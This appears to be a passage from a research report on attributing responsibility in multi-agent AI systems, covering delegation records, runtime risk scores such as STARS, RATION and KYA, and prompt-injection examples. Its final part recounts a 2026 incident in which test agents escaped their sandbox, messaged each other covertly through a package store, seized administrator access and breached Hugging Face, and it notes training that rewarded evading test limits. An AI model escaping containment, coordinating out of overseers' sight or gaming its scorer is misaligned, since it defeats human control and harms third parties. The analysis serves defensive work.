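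The entry can still be wrong, because it contains only what the software wrote. Here it correctly names the orchestrator as planner, but it doesn't show that the idea came from a web page. The planner can also be hard to identify if the orchestrator's brief was vague and the sub-agent filled in the details.

SARC computes the authority field as the intersection of the permissions along the chain, meaning the permissions that every member has:

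authority at depth k = authority(p₀) ∩ authority(p₁) ∩ … ∩ authority(pₖ)

Here p₀ is the principal and pₖ the agent that acts. Adding another agent can shrink the result but never enlarge it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses the same rule and calls the whole chain a composite principal. Existing permission systems usually check only the most recent caller's permissions. Suppose an intern who is not allowed to read contracts asks the orchestrator for one. A system that checks only the mail sub-agent would allow the request, because the mail sub-agent is allowed to read every file. The intersection excludes contracts because the intern lacks that permission.

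Tallam argues that this solves the confused deputy problem by design. It does in the intern's case, but not in the case of the supplier's page. The employee, the orchestrator and the mail sub-agent may all read contracts and write to outsiders, so the intersection includes both permissions and the message goes out. The reader has neither permission, but it isn't in the chain because it influenced the order without delegating anything. The intersection would stop the message only if the employee's authority for this task were narrower than usual, for example "read web pages and send mail to purchasing". A person or program would have to work out such a limit for every request.

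Tallam's design would also help in this case, because it can forbid an agent from messaging outsiders once it has read confidential material in the same session. So would Besanson's proposal to label data with its source, so that an important action based on a stranger's web page needs human review. Surapani and colleagues likewise want a system to check both graphs before each tool call, because the delegation graph shows what authority is available and the information graph shows whether the content behind the request is allowed to trigger its use.

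In practice, the intersection also requires the orchestrator to have every permission that its sub-agents use, because an orchestrator that may not send mail can't have a sub-agent send any. An attacker who compromises the orchestrator therefore gains broad permissions. The tools must also enforce the computed authority. If the mail server checks only the mail sub-agent's own password, the intersection has no effect.

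A task may have several principals. For a purchase, the person requesting it, a manager and the finance department may all have to agree. By default, Besanson requires every relevant principal to authorise the action, and allows a system to accept authorisation from any one of them only if its designers specified this in advance, as for an emergency override.

### What has been measured

The best measurements cover the delay from recording an action rather than a delegation. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay hardly matters. However, Aegis recorded only the agent that made the call and its session, not the full chain of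 delegation above it. The researchers list capturing that chain across different agent frameworks as an open problem.

| Proposal | Tested | Argued or specified only |
|---|---|---|
| *Auditable Agents* | Overhead of checking and recording tool calls | Recording the full chain at run time |
| HDP | Working software exists, but the paper describes no experiment | Resistance to forged hops, speed |
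| SARC | Simulated purchasing task | Records and authority across several agents |
| Tallam's architecture | Core of the permission engine | Protection of live agents |

Dalugoda states that checking a token with ten hops takes less than 2 milliseconds, which is plausible because it requires eleven signature checks of at most 0.1 milliseconds each. The token's resistance to forgery follows from its well-studied signature scheme. Neither argument covers what happens when agents in a busy system lose tokens, skip hops or sign misleading summaries. Those failures seem much more likely than a broken signature scheme.

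Besanson simulated 50 series of 1,000 purchase orders, using assumed processing times. A checking program found an attribution chain for every action, but it tested only that the chain wasn't empty, so a chain that named just the acting agent would have passed. Tallam reports that the permission engine narrowed authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam leaves testing against a benchmark with live agents to later work.

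Nian and colleagues also report a way to recover part of the record when the logs are gone. A secret key slightly alters the statistics of the words each agent writes, and an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, the score fell to 22% to 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the competing methods scored 4% or less, so this measure may be stricter than picking one agent. The method recovers who wrote the text and in what order, but not who delegated the work. The same research group built both Aegis and this method, and the paper calls for independent replication.

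Few firms seem to have even the first link of the chain. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which 21.9% of organisations gave their agents their own identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, a log entry with that key doesn't show which one acted, so the recovered chain has length zero. A vendor's survey is a rough guide at best, but Dalugoda cites a similar finding from an index of 30 deployed agent products, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically.

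### Chains that cross organisations

Suppose a firm's orchestrator sends a contract to a translation company's agent, which passes the scanned pages to a third company's text-recognition agent, and that agent leaks them. The firm's log records the handoff to the translation company but nothing after it. The text-recognition company's log starts with a request made under a key that the translation company uses for all its customers, so the key doesn't identify the firm. Even if all three companies' logs are accurate, no shared task number links their entries for this contract.

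As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised an action at the third or fourth delegation. OAuth works well for one delegation. A later extension can name several agents in sequence, but Dalugoda notes that it needs a reachable authorisation server and creates a new token at each exchange. A draft standard for agent identity still had the placeholder "TODO Security" instead of a security section. Companies also describe permissions in different terms, so a program can't reliably check that each company passed on less authority than it had received.

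A token like HDP's would help, because the text-recognition company could check it with only the firm's public key and the session number. But the token includes the employee's identifier, and deleting that before passing the token on would invalidate the first signature. The firm could instead identify the employee by a code that only it can match to a person. Outsiders could then confirm that the firm had recorded an authorisation, but they would depend on the firm to learn whose it was.

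Otsuka and colleagues propose research into signatures in both directions, where each agent signs for the party that gave it the task and for the one it passes the task to. If the translation company later omitted its hop, the firm would still hold a signed receipt for the task. One careless company could therefore no longer break the chain unnoticed, although two colluding companies could omit the same delegation.

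The firm's relationship with the other companies determines what it can demand from them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. In the first, the firm can order every log to be opened. In the second, a contract could require shared task numbers and access to records after a failure. In an open environment, the firm may not know who operates the agent that did the harm, and the only reliable precaution may be not to give that agent the contract.

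### Whether the orchestrator should answer for its sub-agents

An orchestrator is software, so holding it answerable means that the people who run it must repair it, pay for the damage or both. One reason to do so is that the orchestrator chose the sub-agent, wrote its brief and is often the only component with both the user's request and the sub-agents' reports. Another is the risk of what Besanson calls constraint laundering, in which an agent that may not do something passes the work to an agent without that restriction. If only the acting agent were answerable, delegation would be an easy way around any rule. SARC therefore makes sub-agents inherit the orchestrator's restrictions and requires the orchestrator to check any strict rule that a sub-agent lacks the information to check.

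On the opposing view, an orchestrator may have had neither the information nor the power to prevent the act. For example, when a sub-agent summarised the page of Python advice and also deleted a file, the orchestrator didn't know about the deletion and so could not have refused it. Others also make many of the choices that appear to be the orchestrator's. Surapani and colleagues treat the organisation that deploys the agents as a separate layer, which selects the tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials. If that organisation installed only one mail sub-agent, the orchestrator could not have chosen another.

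When decisions are spread over orchestrators, outside services and plug-ins, it becomes unclear who had the right to decide what. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this responsibility ambiguity. Adding a human approval to the chain may not settle it because, as Solozobov notes, a record can't show whether the reviewer examined the decision or merely clicked a button. These conclusions come from analysis, and nobody has yet measured how much harder assigning responsibility becomes as chains get longer.

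The supplier example and the deleted file need different repairs. In the supplier example, the orchestrator's operator should repair the orchestrator, which had the employee's request, saw no mention of a contract in it, and could have chosen not to order the contract sent. In the case of the deleted file, changing the orchestrator's judgement would not help, so the repair belongs in the sub-agent's permissions or in a monitor that can see the sub-agent's tool calls. To tell such cases apart, the record has to include three things that a bare delegation chain leaves out: what the orchestrator had received when it delegated the task, which sub-agents it could have chosen, and whether it could have stopped the action.

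Who pays for the losses is a separate question. An operator can hardly excuse itself by saying that its orchestrator saw only summaries if the operator chose that design. This argument against the operator is strong when one firm runs all the agents, but weaker when the sub-agent belongs to another company that refuses to share its tool records. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and they note that the European Union's AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Companies will probably have to agree by contract, before a failure, how to divide losses. Software that automatically lowers an orchestrator's trust score whenever one of its sub-agents misbehaves would treat the cases of the contract and the deleted file alike.

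## Systems that combine static scores with runtime signals

A program that lowers an orchestrator's trust score relies on what agents did at run time, but it can also use a static estimate of what they could do. The estimate is worth adding if it changes how a firm should respond to the same alarm. Suppose attackers compromise the mail sub-agent in 1 run in 500 and the reader in 1 run in 2,000, and a monitor again detects 95% of compromised runs with a false-positive rate of 2%. After an alarm, the chance that the run is compromised is about 9% for the mail sub-agent and 2% for the reader. The firm could reasonably stop the mail sub-agent's run and only log the reader's. A score for possible damage could help too, since delaying a harmless payment for a few minutes is much less serious than losing the money.

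Three proposals from 2026 combine the two kinds of evidence in different ways. All the test results come from the systems' own developers.

### A new score before every call

*STARS* scores each use of a skill just before it happens. It separates capability risk, which is what the skill could do in general, from activation risk, which is how dangerous this particular call looks. The capability part is a static score that stays the same throughout the run. The activation part uses five signals, each from 0 to 1:

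- intent: risky or destructive wording in the user's request
- arguments: sensitive data, objects or outgoing content in the call
- provenance: how far the agent can trust the earlier tool results
- trajectory: how much risk has built up over the run
- taint: whether untrusted content flows into a powerful action, such as sending a message

With the default weights, the formulas are:

activation = 0.68 × intent + 0.32 × arguments + 0.25 × g × (0.35 × provenance + 0.47 × trajectory + 0.18 × taint)

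combined score = 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × activation

The multiplier g is at least 0.08 and increases with how well the skill fits the user's request. The program rescales each of the two scores to a range of 0 to 1 before combining them. By default, a combined score of 0.10 requires confirmation and a score of 0.70 blocks the call.

The two messages in the supplier example show how this can go wrong. Suppose the contract message scores 0.6 for its arguments and the price message 0.2. Both messages depend on a stranger's web page, so they get the same values for provenance (0.9), trajectory (0.5) and taint (1). With an intent of 0.1, a g of 1 and a static score of 0.25, the contract message gets a final score of 0.72 and the price message 0.71, so the program blocks both. These values are invented, but the problem is general. The taint signal can't distinguish the messages because the prices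 also came from the page. The stretched scale also treats every activation score above 0.32 as the maximum, which removes most of the difference between their arguments.

The multiplier g may also work against its purpose. If a planted line makes an agent use a skill unrelated to the request, g will be low and the evidence from the run will hardly count, even though the mismatch is itself a warning sign.

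The developers tested the scores on a benchmark of 3,000 proposed calls. One test set has 450 calls with attacks of familiar kinds. Another has 450 calls from indirect prompt injection cases, a kind of attack that the data for tuning the system did not include. If a reviewer checked only the 45 calls with the highest scores in each set, these are the numbers of dangerous calls the reviewer would find:

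| Ranking | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8 | 16 |
| Static score only | 9 | 4 |
| Activation score only | 8 | 24 |
| Both | 9 | 25 |

On familiar attacks, no ranking was much better than random. On unfamiliar ones, the runtime signals accounted for nearly all of the performance, and the static score alone was far worse than random. Adding the static score to the activation score put one more dangerous call in the top 45. It helped somewhat more further down the list, raising the reviewer's average precision from 0.405 to 0.439.

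On 500 validation calls, adding three runtime signals (provenance, trajectory and taint) to the two signals from the request raised the number of dangerous calls in the top 50 from 14 to 16. Removing any one of the three left the number at 16, so the ablation doesn't single out any one of them as important. They may carry much the same information, or the test may be too small to distinguish their effects.

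Using the score to block calls is harder than using it to rank them. On the unfamiliar attacks, a lenient pair of thresholds caught 16% of the malicious calls and blocked no harmless ones. A strict pair caught 52% but blocked 34% of the harmless calls, and agents completed only about half of their tasks. *STARS* therefore presents the score mainly as a way to decide which calls people should review first.

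### Rules from the request and budgets from earlier runs

*RATION*, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, sets limits rather than a score before a run, then keeps totals while the agent works. A language model turns the user's request into rules, such as permitted recipients, a maximum per payment or a maximum number of messages. RATION adds limits based on earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. It allows only the tools used in those runs and sets budgets for tool calls, for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and for tokens, each at the 95th percentile of the earlier runs.

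During the run, a program without a language model checks every call. It blocks any call that breaks a rule from the request or uses a tool outside the list. If a call goes over a budget, the program only holds it, asks the agent to reconsider and raises that budget by half:

budget after k warnings = B × 1.5ᵏ

An agent with a budget of 10 calls gets warnings when it attempts its 11th, 16th and 23rd calls, and it can make 33 calls before the fourth warning. A hijacked agent that ignores the warnings can therefore keep making calls for a long time. The rules from the request are stricter because they don't loosen when the agent breaks them.

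In the supplier example, the employee asked for a message to the purchasing team, so the rules would permit only that recipient and the program would block the contract message. This works only if the rules come from the employee's request. *RATION* assumes that the request is trustworthy, which is reasonable for an agent that takes its task directly from a user. If a firm applied it to the mail sub-agent separately, the "request" would be the orchestrator's brief, which already contains the attacker's address, so the program would permit that address. To prevent this, the firm would have to derive the rules once, from the employee's request, and apply them to every agent in the delegation chain.

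In four benchmarks, the developers planted instructions in material that agents read. DTap covers 14 fields of work, AgentDyn has tasks that force agents to change their plans, and AgentDojo and ASB are older.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, *RATION* | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, *RATION* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
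| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

These are strong results. Some of the 13 competing defences let through fewer attacks on DTap or AgentDyn, but only by blocking much of the agents' legitimate work. For example, one defence that limits which tools agents can use cut attack success on DTap to 11.2%, but the agents then completed only 29% of the harmless tasks.

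The ablation adds one part of the system at a time. It gives these attack success rates on AgentDyn and on the telecom tasks in DTap:

| Parts in use | Telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Rules from the request for single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also total limits from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the budgets from earlier runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

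The rules from the request account for 77% of the improvement on the telecom tasks and 85% on AgentDyn. The budgets, which come closest to a running risk score, stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they cut attack success by 4.5 points, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The budgets came last, so they might have stopped more attacks without the other parts. Even so, the rules from the request are the best choice for a firm that can adopt only one of these parts.

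The limits also help when agents make mistakes without an attacker involved. In one test, a web address the user had named returned an ordinary "not found" error, and agents could respond by probing paths nobody had asked for. They behaved unsafely in 83% of runs without a defence and in none with the limits, though judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 12 runs.

A firm may not have records of harmless runs from which to set the budgets and tool lists. When the developers used invented requests instead, security hardly changed, but the share of harmless ASB tasks that agents completed fell from 80% to 48%. When attackers knew about the defence, their success rate on the telecom tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly because they changed the tool descriptions, which *RATION* assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run lowered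 the rate to 1.2%. Sub-agents that use third-party MCP servers would need a similar safeguard from the start.

### A static score that includes delegation

Neither of these systems assigns responsibility to an orchestrator. Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, proposes to do so with a static score and a trust counter. KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is open-source software from the company Veldt Labs. Its static score is:

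S = min(100, A × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …))

The value A is a sum of points. Every agent starts with 5, each tool that can write adds 4, each tool reserved for administrators adds 8, and working without human oversight adds 30. Only the most sensitive kind of data counts, but the points for dangerous powers, such as running code, add up. Each m is a multiplier for a dangerous combination, such as 1.5 for an agent that both runs code and takes input from users. A score of 30 puts an agent in the medium band, 60 in the high band and 85 in the critical band.

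The multipliers raise scores for combinations that a plain sum would rate too low. Quadri scored six example agents with and without them, and two moved up a band with the multipliers, one from 63 to 94 and the other from 57 to 68. But the multipliers apply only to combinations within a single agent's configuration, so they would not catch the lethal trifecta in the supplier example, which involves two agents.

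Another part of the score does look across agents. KYA adds up to 25 points to an orchestrator that delegates to risky agents, once it has observed those agents at work. In the main example, a bank uses an orchestrator and three sub-agents to process loan applications:

| Agent | Static score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Loan orchestrator | 61, including 8 for delegation | High |
| Document-checking sub-agent | 42 | Medium |
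| Sanctions-screening sub-agent | 34 | Medium |
| Risk-review sub-agent | 77 | High |

The scores are hard to verify. Quadri calculates the risk-review score twice, once with no human oversight (30 points) and once with partial oversight (10 points), and gets 77 both times. The points listed in the first version add up to 73, including the starting 5. The stated multiplier of 1.25 should raise that to 91, which is in the critical band, unless some unlisted factor lowers it.

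### Two runtime numbers

While the agents run, KYA counts signals such as an attempt to use a tool outside the agent's permitted list, a leak of protected data or an attempt to reach another customer's data. It uses them in two ways. The first is a "rogue score", normally for the last 24 hours, which it adds to the static score:

rogue score = min(50, Σ w × log₂(1 + c))

Here c is the number of signals of one kind and w is the weight of that kind. Because of the logarithm, going from one signal to three raises the score as much as going from three to seven.

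The second is a trust counter, which doesn't use the static score at all. It starts at 50 and loses a fixed number of points, d, for each signal:

trust after n signals = 50 − n × d

An agent is "neutral" from 40 to 74, "risky" from 15 to 39 and "blocked" below 15. Leaving aside recovery over time, this gives:

| Signal | Points lost | "Risky" at | "Blocked" at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call outside the permitted list | 3 | 4th signal (38) | 12th signal (14) |
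| Data leak | 10 | 2nd signal (30) | 4th signal (10) |
| Attempt to reach another customer's data | 15 | 1st signal (35) | 3rd signal (5) |

One data leak lowers trust to exactly 40, which is still neutral. In the supplier example, the mail sub-agent used only permitted tools, so the counter would stay at 50 unless KYA recognised the contract as protected data. Even then, the contract would already have been leaked, and the orchestrator would still be rated neutral.

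The name "Blocked" is misleading, because Quadri never says that an agent in that band must stop. The program's permission checks can refuse a call, but they don't use the rogue score, so that past misbehaviour does not hold up legitimate work. The trust counter therefore appears to be a record for people to act on.

### The simulated loan attack

Quadri's main test simulates a published attack in which a compromised sub-agent influences an orchestrator that does nothing suspicious itself. In the simulation, the document-checking sub-agent is compromised, and KYA counts that sub-agent's signals against the loan orchestrator. When each run includes one call outside the permitted list, KYA classifies the orchestrator as risky in the fourth run and as blocked in the twelfth.

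Those numbers follow from the subtraction. The test shows that the software can lower the orchestrator's score, but not how often a real attack would produce a signal that lowers it. The simulation used the developer's own version of the attack, not the original code.

The timing also depends on what counts as one signal. In another of Quadri's examples, one attempt to export applicants' data triggers three alarms, because the agent lacks permission for the tool, the action breaks a data policy and the tool is outside the permitted list. If all three counted, at 2, 2 and 3 points, each attempt would carry a 7-point penalty, and the orchestrator would be rated risky at the second attempt and blocked at the sixth.

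Quadri concludes that neither the delegation points nor the counter is enough alone. The figures for calls outside the permitted list suggest something more modest:

| Parts in use | Static score | Trust after four runs | "Risky" at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 61 (high) | 38 | 4th run |
| Counter only | 53 (medium) | 38 | 4th run |
| Delegation points only | 61 (high) | 50 | Never |

The delegation points raise the orchestrator's static score from 53 to 61, which is enough to put it on the list for closer review before it starts work. Combining that score with the runtime counter doesn't detect the attack any sooner, because the counter crosses its threshold in the fourth run with or without the delegation points.

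The delegation points are also unrelated to how this attack entered the system. The orchestrator received them for delegating to the risk-review sub-agent, but the attack compromised the document-checking agent, whose own score was only medium. A bank that inspected the risk-review sub-agent because of the score of 61 would have inspected the wrong agent.

A designer could link the two parts by using the 8 delegation points to lower the orchestrator's starting trust from 50 to 42. The orchestrator would then become risky at its first call outside the permitted list and blocked at its tenth. False alarms would also make it risky or blocked sooner, so the change would need testing on ordinary runs. KYA's combined total already links the two parts more weakly, since an orchestrator at 61 needs 24 more points to become critical and one at 53 needs 32. The ablation doesn't test whether this total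 identifies compromised orchestrators earlier or more accurately.

### Charging the orchestrator, the sub-agent or both

Quadri's description of KYA is inconsistent about which agent loses trust when a sub-agent misbehaves. Quadri first says that the program deducts points from the orchestrator and not the sub-agent, but in a later worked example both lose points.

The difference matters when several orchestrators share a sub-agent. Suppose three orchestrators use the same document-checking sub-agent, and it makes four calls outside its permitted list while working for each of them. Each orchestrator's trust score falls to 38. If only the orchestrators lose points, the compromised sub-agent still has a score of 50, and a fourth orchestrator considering it gets no warning. If the sub-agent loses points too, its 12 signals bring its score down to 14, well below the orchestrators' scores, and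 the firm can see that it is what the three have in common.

Counting a failure against both agents is therefore better for finding the fault, however a firm assigns responsibility. Quadri also tested cases in which a sub-agent's misbehavior would otherwise not have changed the orchestrator's score, and reports that the score changed correctly in all of them. This again checks only that the software follows its rule, so it doesn't show whether the orchestrator was at fault.

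### What "89% detected" means

The counter's accuracy depends on the signals it counts. To test these signals, Quadri ran 1,200 hostile prompts from two public attack tools, PyRIT and Garak, and reports that KYA detected 1,068 of them (89%). That figure includes attacks that KYA logged but let through, as well as those it blocked. Quadri acknowledges that a firm that doesn't act on the logged cases has much weaker protection than the total suggests.

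The prompts mostly came from known attack templates, and many of the 132 misses were prompt injections spread over several conversation turns. Quadri suggests that the misses fit an undecidability theorem, but that theorem, like the result of Melo and colleagues, doesn't determine the error rate on a particular set of attacks. A better detector could well catch many of the 132.

There is no matching false-positive rate from ordinary work. In a control run, an orchestrator with harmless sub-agents caused no false alarms, but one simulated run is little evidence about a system that handles thousands of tasks a day. Without that rate, a firm can't predict how quickly false alarms will reduce trust in honest orchestrators.

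### Busy orchestrators lose trust faster

The trust counter adds up signals without dividing them by the number of tasks. Suppose one orchestrator delegates 40 tasks, and 3 of them produce a call outside the permitted list. Another delegates 4,000 tasks, and 12 of them do. The first gets a trust score of 41, which is neutral, with a rate of 7.5%. The second gets a score of 14, which is blocked, even though its rate is only 0.3%.

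KYA lets trust recover over time, which softens this problem, but Quadri gives no rate of recovery. With a steady recovery of r points a day, N tasks a day and q signals per task, each costing 3 points, the score after t days is roughly:

trust = 50 + t × (r − 3 × q × N)

Suppose r is 6 and q is 0.2%. An orchestrator with 1,000 tasks a day gets two signals a day and loses 6 points, which it recovers, so its score stays at 50. If its workload doubles and its sub-agents behave as before, it loses 12 points a day, recovers 6, and is blocked after six days. Recovery lets an orchestrator handle a limited workload without losing trust, but above that limit its score still depends on how many tasks it runs.

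Dividing by the number of tasks would correct the comparison, but it would also let an attacker hide a serious leak in a large volume of honest work. One stolen contract in 4,000 tasks is a rate of 0.025%. A firm could use rates for minor signals, such as calls outside the permitted list, and investigate every data leak.

KYA lets customers make penalties stricter than the defaults but not milder, so that nobody can quietly weaken the rules. This also makes it harder to quickly correct a penalty that is too strict. If a busy orchestrator is repeatedly blocked because 3 points per signal is too many, only an administrator of the whole platform can lower the default. Quadri set the defaults from expert judgment, published guidance and the company's own attack tests, and names calibration against real data as the most important remaining work.

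## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about detection and attribution

Calibrating penalties like KYA's would require records of real failures, but few published cases include detailed records. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were. The agents had no direct internet access, their instructions limited them to one specified flaw, and nobody told them to attack another company.

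Three first-hand accounts cover the case. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the victim's side, and OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. The third is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's account is not fully independent of the other two, because METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied, gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, and took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines.

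### Twelve days in July

OpenAI's report gives many of the events to the minute, so most of the delays can be computed:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Days since the agents got out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet | July 8, 00:06 | 0 |
| Agents first extract internal data from Hugging Face | July 11, 04:38 | 3.2 |
| Hugging Face notices and cuts off access | July 13 | 5 to 6 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 |
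| OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | July 20 | 12 to 13 |
| OpenAI tells Hugging Face | July 20 | 12 to 13 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion well before the company running the agents did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". The last attacker action it recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, the day it cut off the agents' access. If Hugging Face noticed the intrusion that Monday, before the last action, the delay was between 43 and 58 hours. A language model that sorts security signals had flagged the attack. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a signal may have gone unanswered over the weekend.

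OpenAI's alarm came 8.3 days after the intrusion began and nearly six days after the last recovered action. The monitoring tool had reacted to the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the tool would not have raised this alarm, and someone would have had to find the connection another way.

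Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's systems. Measuring only the delay before detection therefore understates how long the agents could continue.

The remaining steps were faster. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face between 12 and 36 hours after the alarm and told Hugging Face the same day. By then, Hugging Face had been investigating for about a week without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the link public on July 21.

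### Where the chronologies differ

Press reports disagree about how long the attack lasted, partly because they count different things. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes one agent system acting "over a weekend", much like Hugging Face's first disclosure. SANS, a security training organisation, gives about four days. Hugging Face's later timeline, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the recovered actions from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, or four and a half days. Another passage from the timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, gives "roughly two and a half days" but covers only the time inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure.

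According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about two-thirds of the 17,613 recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. The news site breached.company later corrected the phrases "one agent" and "a weekend" in coverage of the intrusion, including its own.

Two smaller differences affect the order of events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under July 16, but OpenAI's report dates it to July 17. The companies' timelines differ on when the agents first controlled an outside computer that they used as a base. Dubach cites Hugging Face's time of 04:01 on July 9 for the first high-privilege command there. OpenAI's first confirmed time for running any code on what appears to be the same computer is 08:30. Hugging Face had the logs from that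 computer, so the earlier time is probably more accurate.

### Earlier warnings

The count of 11.5 days starts with the agents' escape on July 8, but OpenAI's agents had behaved in similar ways since May. They had used a shared software store, which supplied them with program packages, to leave each other messages and later to reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The dates in OpenAI's report give the following delays, all from episodes that involved several agents:

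| What the agents did | Start (UTC) | Noticed | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for each other | May 12, 17:06 | Around May 26 | About 2 weeks | Incident leaders remained unaware of the messages |
| Took administrator control of the store | June 26, 20:15 | June 27, through related activity | 4 to 28 hours | Tests continued |
| Kept that control | June 26, 20:15 | July 5, 19:50 | 9 days | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests on July 7 |
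| Reached the internet again | July 8, 00:06 | July 19, 12:03 | 11.5 days | OpenAI stopped the tests |

The June 27 alarm is the most instructive. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store as a message board. In a benchmark, this would probably count as a successful detection and at least a partial attribution. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

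To make that decision, the responders needed a rule about when to stop a test, and perhaps someone with the authority to stop it. Better detection would not have helped much. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. For the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

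The repair of July 5 and 6 also fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the flaw that the agents had used, but kept giving them tests that made them look for another way out. The agents reached the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

### Seven hundred agents and no appointed orchestrator

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and no permission to communicate with the others. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

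The system was designed without an orchestrator, but some agents began to act as orchestrators. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine that had received work directly or indirectly from this agent. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

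No principal had given any of these agents authority over the others. A delegation record of the kind HDP or SARC proposes would have linked each agent to OpenAI's test, but could have missed every assignment on the message board. It would have identified the responsible organisation without showing how the agents came to act together.

It is also hard to say which agent caused the intrusion. On July 9, one agent suggested on the board that Hugging Face might hold useful data. On July 10, another found working login credentials that people had exposed online, and shared them. The next morning, the same agent was the first to break in. A third reproduced the break-in and told the others, and a fourth extended the attack that afternoon. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in.

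Several agents also often found the same thing independently. Two agents gained control of the machine beneath their test environment on the same day, without help from each other. Other agents had set up a message board about five hours before the main one. If any one agent had behaved correctly, another could well have done the same thing in its place, so there may be no single decisive step as Zhang and colleagues define it.

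For a developer who wants to prevent a repeat, the causes that the agents shared are more useful, because a firm that removed all 700 agents but kept the same model and tasks would probably have the same problem again. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for getting around the limits of their test environment.

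The two reports disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find the test's solutions. METR concludes that they were mostly looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had good evidence that their tasks were impossible. Storing the solutions more securely would address only the search OpenAI describes.

### How the two companies found the link

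Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attackers did but didn't know which organisation was behind them. OpenAI could identify its own agents but didn't know that they had attacked Hugging Face. The companies made the connection only when they compared their findings.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account on a third company's service. When the responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

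OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. If Hugging Face had found the network name by then and mentioned it, OpenAI could have learned the truth three days earlier. A shared identifier for each test, attached to every outgoing request, might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI on the first day. Agents that have escaped their test environment can't be relied on to attach the identifier, so the network would have to add it.

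A victim that can't identify the source of an intrusion doesn't know whether it is dealing with a crime or an accident. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by July 16. Its chief executive later said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The records behind the reconstruction

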